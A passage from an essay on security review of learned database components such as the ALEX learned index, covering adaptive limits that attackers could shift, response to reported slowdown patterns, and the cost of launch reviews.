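Saxena and colleagues also suggest that operators who don't know the right limits could start with loose ones and let the system tighten them based on its own behaviour. This would be risky for a security limit because customers influence that behaviour. An attacker who sends unusual insertions for weeks could make them look normal. The database team should let the system suggest new limits but have an engineer approve them.

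### Responding to a reported weakness

A researcher might report a new pattern of keys that makes lookups ten times slower without reaching the memory cap. The provider needs a public address for such reports and a test server where engineers can reproduce the slowdown. It also needs someone with the authority to switch off the learned index at any hour, because waiting for the next review meeting would leave customers exposed.

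The operator first returns the affected customers to B-trees. Engineers save a copy of the index's structure and the recent insertion log before the rebuild destroys the evidence. They then work out which keys caused the problem, but they should not delete them without asking the customer. After fixing the index, the team repeats all the tests and adds the reported pattern to them.

AWS analyses every significant event, even if customers did not notice it, and uses the results to improve its questions. It advises other companies to draw questions from past incidents, near misses, and failures that worry them but have not happened yet. Learned components have few known incidents, so most of the first questions will have to come from published attacks. A provider that runs several learned components should also share each new finding with the other components' teams, because a query optimizer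 may have the same weakness as an index.

### Is the process worth the effort?

This process may take too much work for a component meant to save a few gigabytes. No published study has measured how much work such a review takes for a learned component, but existing reviews offer ways to limit it. AWS keeps its checklists short by leaving out medium and low risks, and lets teams assess themselves. KEP-1194 treats delay as appropriate while developers improve a feature, but harmful when they are waiting for a free reviewer. It calls for training new reviewers and measuring how many reviews the team completes. Most single-user components would need only the short form. In the database case, the early review could save work, because the team would learn before writing any code that a safe fallback would use up the memory it hoped to save.

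A good ordinary review would find only some of these problems. AWS already asks teams how they limit their customers' requests and whether they have tested a surge from a single customer. But a surge of ordinary keys would not have revealed the weakness in ALEX. In the experiments by Schuster and colleagues, the index needed just over 10 GB for several hundred million ordinary insertions, while a similar number of hostile ones exhausted 512 GB. AWS's sample questions also don't cover what one customer could learn about another. Instead of forming a second committee, a company with an effective launch review can add questions about hostile inputs, information flows and retraining to that review, and invite someone who can judge the answers.

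The objection about retraining is harder to answer, because ALEX refits parts of itself whenever they fill up, perhaps thousands of times a day, and nobody can approve each version. An approval can still cover the rules around the model, such as the memory cap, the separate indexes and the ban on duplicate keys. Conventional code enforces these rules, so they work the same way after every refit.

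Lookup speed has no such protection. An index that passed the test in January may be much slower in June, after a customer has added millions of unusual keys, so the provider has to repeat the measurement on the live index. The objection would be right about a component that had no limits outside the model and whose effects nobody could measure in service. Reviewers should refuse to let such a component learn online.
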